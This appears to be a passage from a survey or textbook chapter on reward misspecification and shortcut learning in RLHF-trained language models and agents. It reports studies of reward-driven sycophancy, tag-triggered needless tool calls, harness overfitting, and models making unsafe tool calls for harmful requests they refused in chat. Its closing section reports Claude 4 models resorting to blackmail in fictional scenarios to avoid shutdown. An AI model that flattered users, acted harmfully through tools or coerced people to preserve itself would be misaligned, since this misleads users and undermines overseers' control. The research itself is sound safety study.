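Even a modest bonus for agreement can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

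π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its answers, and agreeing adds 1 to the score. The share rises to 54% with β = 1 and 76% with β = 2. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the share rises to 3% and 7%. The same faulty reward therefore raises the share much less when the starting model already gives the correct answer with high probability.

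Shapira and colleagues trace the bonus to raters who favor agreement. Written instructions may not remove it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviors. The researchers fitted it to the choices of a language model following a written constitution that explicitly discourages flattery, but the weight on flattery still came out positive. Because the weight was visible, they could replace it with a penalty, which substantially reduced how much users' stated opinions influenced the scores.

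A reward model's preference for a feature is not always a mistake, because people sometimes share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. A language model rewrote answers to add one feature, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions contained traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority of judges in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. For lists, they disagreed in only about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too.

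### Counterfactual pairs and length penalties

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used such rewrites for training. They added the unwanted feature to the losing answer of a pair and trained the reward model to keep scoring the original winner higher. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
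| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The last two got worse because the reward models had favored flattery and lists no more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Overcorrection is a risk when the added feature appears only in losing answers.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train reward models without naming the unwanted features. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The method also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward style when neither answer is relevant. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

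An easier correction is to edit the trained network. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that separates long answers from short ones, much as Hilton and colleagues had removed the buzzsaw feature. The method worked for length and hedging with little loss of accuracy, but it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

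Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The researchers suggest that the pressure to be brief discouraged hedging, which reward models already score low. The penalty clearly caused the loss of accuracy, but it may have done so in other ways too.

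Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature, even if the testers know every answer's true reward. In the proof, the reward model and test data stay the same, but changing the starting policy changes the outcome from improvement to harm. Testers therefore have to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and measure several features of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had worked.

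### Wrong reward or wrong policy

With reward confusion, the policy may be doing exactly what earns the highest score, whereas the CoinRun policy learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Both failures can produce the same behavior. For example, a chatbot could agree with users' mistakes for either reason, and the transcript would look the same. The reward model may have scored agreement higher, or it may have scored correct answers higher but the users in training were nearly always right, so the policy learned to agree with them.

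One can tell whether the reward model or the policy's training is at fault by having the reward model score both the actual behavior and the desired one. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the spinning policy and only 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward, so the reward model was at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learned reward from the largest dataset gave 191 to the policy trained on it and 816 to the better runner. The learned reward was roughly right, but reinforcement learning had failed to find a good policy. This differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the policy does well in the situations it trained on.

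A reward model can fail this test without being the cause of the policy's failure. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons from ordinary CoinRun levels might learn to score reaching the wall instead of touching the coin, and would then misjudge any level where the coin had been moved. But its scores would match the true reward in ordinary levels, so a policy trained there would learn the same thing from either. Correcting the reward model would not change the policy unless the policy also trained in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

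## Language-model agents that choose tools by surface cues

A language model can act as an agent by calling tools. It writes a search query or some code in a fixed format, and the software around it runs the request and returns the result as text. Engineers often train this skill with reinforcement learning on questions that have known answers. Checking answers against a key avoids a reward model's biases toward long answers and answers that agree with the user, but the agent can still learn to call a tool for the wrong reason.

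Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 math problems, for which running Python code helps. In each training run, they tagged all the questions of one kind. One tag, placed before the factual questions, looked like an entry number from a web index. It had no bearing on whether a question required a search, but in training it always appeared where searching helped.

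The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without PPO's critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case. Answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that every step of an episode gets the same credit, because a positive advantage strengthens everything in the answer and a negative one weakens it. There were 30 training steps of 64 questions each, so the model saw each question about twice.

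To measure a tag's influence, Yang and colleagues gave the trained model the same test questions with and without the tag:

Δ = (tool-call rate with the tag) − (tool-call rate without the tag)

Only the tag changes, so this is an intervention test. The test used math problems, where a web search is useless. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

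| Tag on factual questions in training | Test problems | Search rate with tag | Search rate without | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| "Reference" | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| "Reference" | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
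| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

The web-index tag raised the rate of needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. The tags changed the search rate by less than 2 points in the untrained model and in models trained without tags.

### Why grading the answers misses the problem

The web-index tag hardly affected accuracy on GSM8K. An agent can search the web for a word problem, ignore the results and still solve it correctly. The agent wasted a search on two problems out of five, but a benchmark that grades only final answers would show a difference of 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

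Rewarding only the answer doesn't correct the habit in training either. A response with the right answer earns a reward of 1 with or without a needless search, so GRPO reinforces both kinds of response. In this experiment, the tag also never appeared on a math problem in training, so no update could weaken its effect on math problems.

By contrast, the answer-format tag, an instruction to put the final answer between two markers, reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%, which an ordinary test would catch. The extra searches cannot explain the whole loss, because even if each one had ruined an answer, they would account for only 9.5 of the 11.8 points. The instruction barely affected the untrained model, so training seems to have also linked it to some other habit, perhaps a way of answering that suits factual questions.

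### Which tags became triggers

Yang and colleagues also added tags that suggest Python, such as the header of a notebook cell, to the math problems. These tags did not produce a comparable rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest effect was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points on the same test for a model trained without tags.

The researchers attribute the difference to competence. During training, the model's accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math problems stayed between 45% and 50%. If they are right, a tag can become a trigger for a tool only if the agent has learned to use the tool well.

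The tags' meaning could also have explained the difference, so the researchers swapped the tags. Search-like tags on the math problems still produced no meaningful rise in needless Python calls. Code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. So skill with a tool was not enough to cause needless calls, and the tag also had to suggest the tool. Perhaps the model already weakly associated web indexes with searching from its earlier training on text, and reinforcement learning strengthened that association.

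The evidence for competence is weaker than for meaning, because the researchers observed competence but did not vary it. The factual and math questions also differed in subject and in the tool they required. A longer run in which the model did get better at math would be a more direct test.

Yang and colleagues then weakened the correlation by putting the answer-format tag on some math problems too.

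| Tagged training questions that were factual | Δ on DeepMath (points) | Δ on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped a great deal, whereas here exceptions in 20% of the tagged questions left more than half of the effect on DeepMath. One likely reason is that an agent that misses the coin earns nothing, while one that searches needlessly can still earn the full reward, so it learns less from each exception.

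The table suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each row comes from a single training run with one random seed. Agents in the colored-shapes mazes made opposite choices when only the seed differed, so a second set of runs might put the drop somewhere else or make it look gradual. The researchers also used only one fairly small model and invented the tags, so the size of the effect in a commercial agent is unknown.

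### A penalty for each needless call

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues rewarded the choice of tool as well as the answer. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, read the question and each tool call and judged whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each needless call cost 0.5:

total reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of needless calls)

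Suppose a group of eight answers to a math problem includes six right ones, half of which contain one needless search.

| Answers | Reward for the answer only | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, no search | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 3 right, needless search | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| 2 wrong, no search | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.44 |

Without the penalty, the update strengthens the searches as much as the direct solutions. Adding the penalty makes the update slightly discourage correct answers that include a needless search. The judge assesses each call separately, but the method combines the penalties into one total per answer, so it still relies on comparing whole answers.

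After training with the penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the tagged math problems, and its accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92%. However, an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on this test. A full evaluation would also need to check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

The method also depends on how the judge's instructions define necessity. They tell GPT-5 Nano to treat double-checking and simple arithmetic as unnecessary, which would discourage some sensible caution. GPT-5 Nano also graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect both parts of the reward.

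### When the cue improves the score

A tag adds little to a question that is obviously about math. A model is more likely to rely on cues when the task itself is hard to judge, as in *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to rate the quality of images, rewarding ratings close to those of human viewers. For about 90% of the training images, a line in the prompt took one form if the image was highly rated and another if it was poorly rated. For a control model, they shuffled the same lines among the images.

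The table shows the rank correlation between each model's ratings and people's, which is 1 if they put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In each cell, the first figure is for the model trained with the informative cue and the second is for the control.

| Line in the prompt | Cue fits the image | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| States that the source is good or bad | 0.881, 0.823 | −0.027, 0.819 |
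| Suggests a rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.878, 0.814 | −0.011, 0.817 |
| Repeats a neutral sentence eight times or once | 0.891, 0.822 | 0.594, 0.825 |
| Gives the letter A or B | 0.843, 0.818 | 0.799, 0.819 |

All four cues made the model look better when they matched the images, and worse than the control when the researchers reversed them. Even the length of an irrelevant passage had a large effect, whereas mismatched tags had barely affected the search agent. Here the cue improves on the model's own assessment of the image, so the best training score requires using it, which may explain the difference. D'Amour and colleagues called this a structural conflict, as with the surgeons' ink marks around moles.

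Shuffling the cues also removed a weakness the model had before training. The untrained model rated the same image 0.82 points higher on average when the prompt suggested a rating of 4.5 instead of 1.5. After training with shuffled suggestions, the difference was 0.007. So reinforcement learning can make a model less dependent on a cue if the cue varies independently of the reward.

### Familiar tools in a new format

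An agent's harness, the software that writes the prompt, describes the tools and carries out the model's calls, usually stays the same throughout training and can act as an unnoticed cue. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on simple web tasks. Each observation listed fields such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. Reversing the order of the fields without changing their contents cut the success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the actions as a list left the success rate nearly unchanged, at 86.0%.

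These tasks are small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could confirm that the best decisions had not changed. They write the policy's return J as

J = C − M

where C, the ceiling, is the best return any policy could get with that harness, and M, the mismatch, is what this policy loses through its own decisions. (Their return includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.) Reversing the fields left C at 0.438 but raised M from 0.015 to 0.484, so J fell from 0.423 to −0.046.

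The same formula explains why a better harness can fail a quick test. A new harness may raise the ceiling but raise the mismatch even more, because the policy has learned the old harness. Mu and colleagues tested this by moving trained models between six harnesses. They picked nine moves that lowered the return at first but could still lead to a gain, and trained each model further in its new harness. In all seven moves that raised the ceiling, the retrained model beat the original model in its original harness. The other two moves brought no gain.

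Language models are sensitive to prompt format even without reinforcement learning, so it is useful to compare a trained agent with the model it started from. Kim and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent that does household chores in a text-based simulator. The agent trained with 13 tools, such as "Go" and "Take". The researchers then merged these into five tools with new names and formats, and the prompt described them correctly. Averaged over three training runs, the GRPO agent completed 2.7% of the tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model before training.

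This is a capability failure because the agent can no longer act effectively, whereas the agent that searches the web for a math problem uses its tool competently but at the wrong time. Training with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives steps in the same episode different credit, did not prevent the failure. After the change, 81.2% of the agent's calls were invalid, and it often made up plausible tool names, such as "GoToLocation". The old format had been correct at every step of training, so better credit assignment created no incentive to read the descriptions.

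Giving the agent richer tool descriptions, a list of the tools available at each step, and a note of what it was carrying reduced GiGPO's loss from 47.8 to 17.3 points. The agent also had this information during the test, so some of the benefit may come from having it then rather than from better training.

Reinforcement learning does not always make a model more dependent on tool names. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced the names of tools with meaningless labels. For two of the tools, a model trained with 40 steps of reinforcement learning kept 92% to 93% of its accuracy, while models trained on demonstrations kept 49% to 78%. But before the renaming, the reinforcement learning model had an accuracy of only about 54%, compared with about 82% for the model trained most heavily on demonstrations. Both scored between 50% and 57% afterward, so the difference in retained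 accuracy reflects their starting points more than which model was better.

### Larger models and varied harnesses

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and rephrased text reduced accuracy by less than 5%, but misleading tool names and descriptions reduced it by roughly 40%. Larger size alone did not solve the problem. Agents are supposed to rely on tool descriptions, so part of this loss does not come from a shortcut in the usual sense. The average includes models with and without reinforcement learning for tool use, so it does not show what that training contributed.

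The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered prompts and tool lists. It did about as well as an ordinarily trained model under normal conditions. It closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by misleading tool names and descriptions, and about 27% of the gap caused by tools that returned errors, though no tools returned errors during its training.

Developers of larger coding agents now vary the harness deliberately. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, KwaiKAT Team (2026) warns that a model trained in one fixed harness can overfit to it. The team therefore randomizes tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates. Software tests determine the reward, so the same task works with any of these variations. However, the team evaluated the finished model in a single harness, so its main results do not show how much the randomization helped.

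*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tested one model on the same tasks in eight harness configurations and found that its abilities carried over well, which the paper links to the variety of tools and formats in training. That explanation is plausible, but training on varied formats does not always produce transfer. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on seven versions of the tool formats raised scores by 3.0 points on those versions but by only 0.3 on others.

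### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Giving a model tools can also change whether it behaves safely. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and with tools for tasks such as transferring money or changing a student's grade. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat. When given tools, they made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The rate for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was 23%.

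The model with the lowest rate of unsafe calls used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It looked safer mainly because it seldom acted. An explicit safety reminder in the prompt reduced unsafe calls but did not eliminate them.

The prompts in the tool setting also named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Gupta and colleagues also measured the models' activations along a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was lower with tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

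Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That training had been enough when people used models mainly for chat, but it did not carry over reliably to agents. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

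The researchers then added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. The model's behavior in the agent scenarios still improved faster, an effect the researchers call small but significant. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

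Training can carry over to deployment without resembling it, though. Kutasov and colleagues also wrote chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives reasoned advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misbehavior in the agent scenarios to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test did. This result depended on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 19%.
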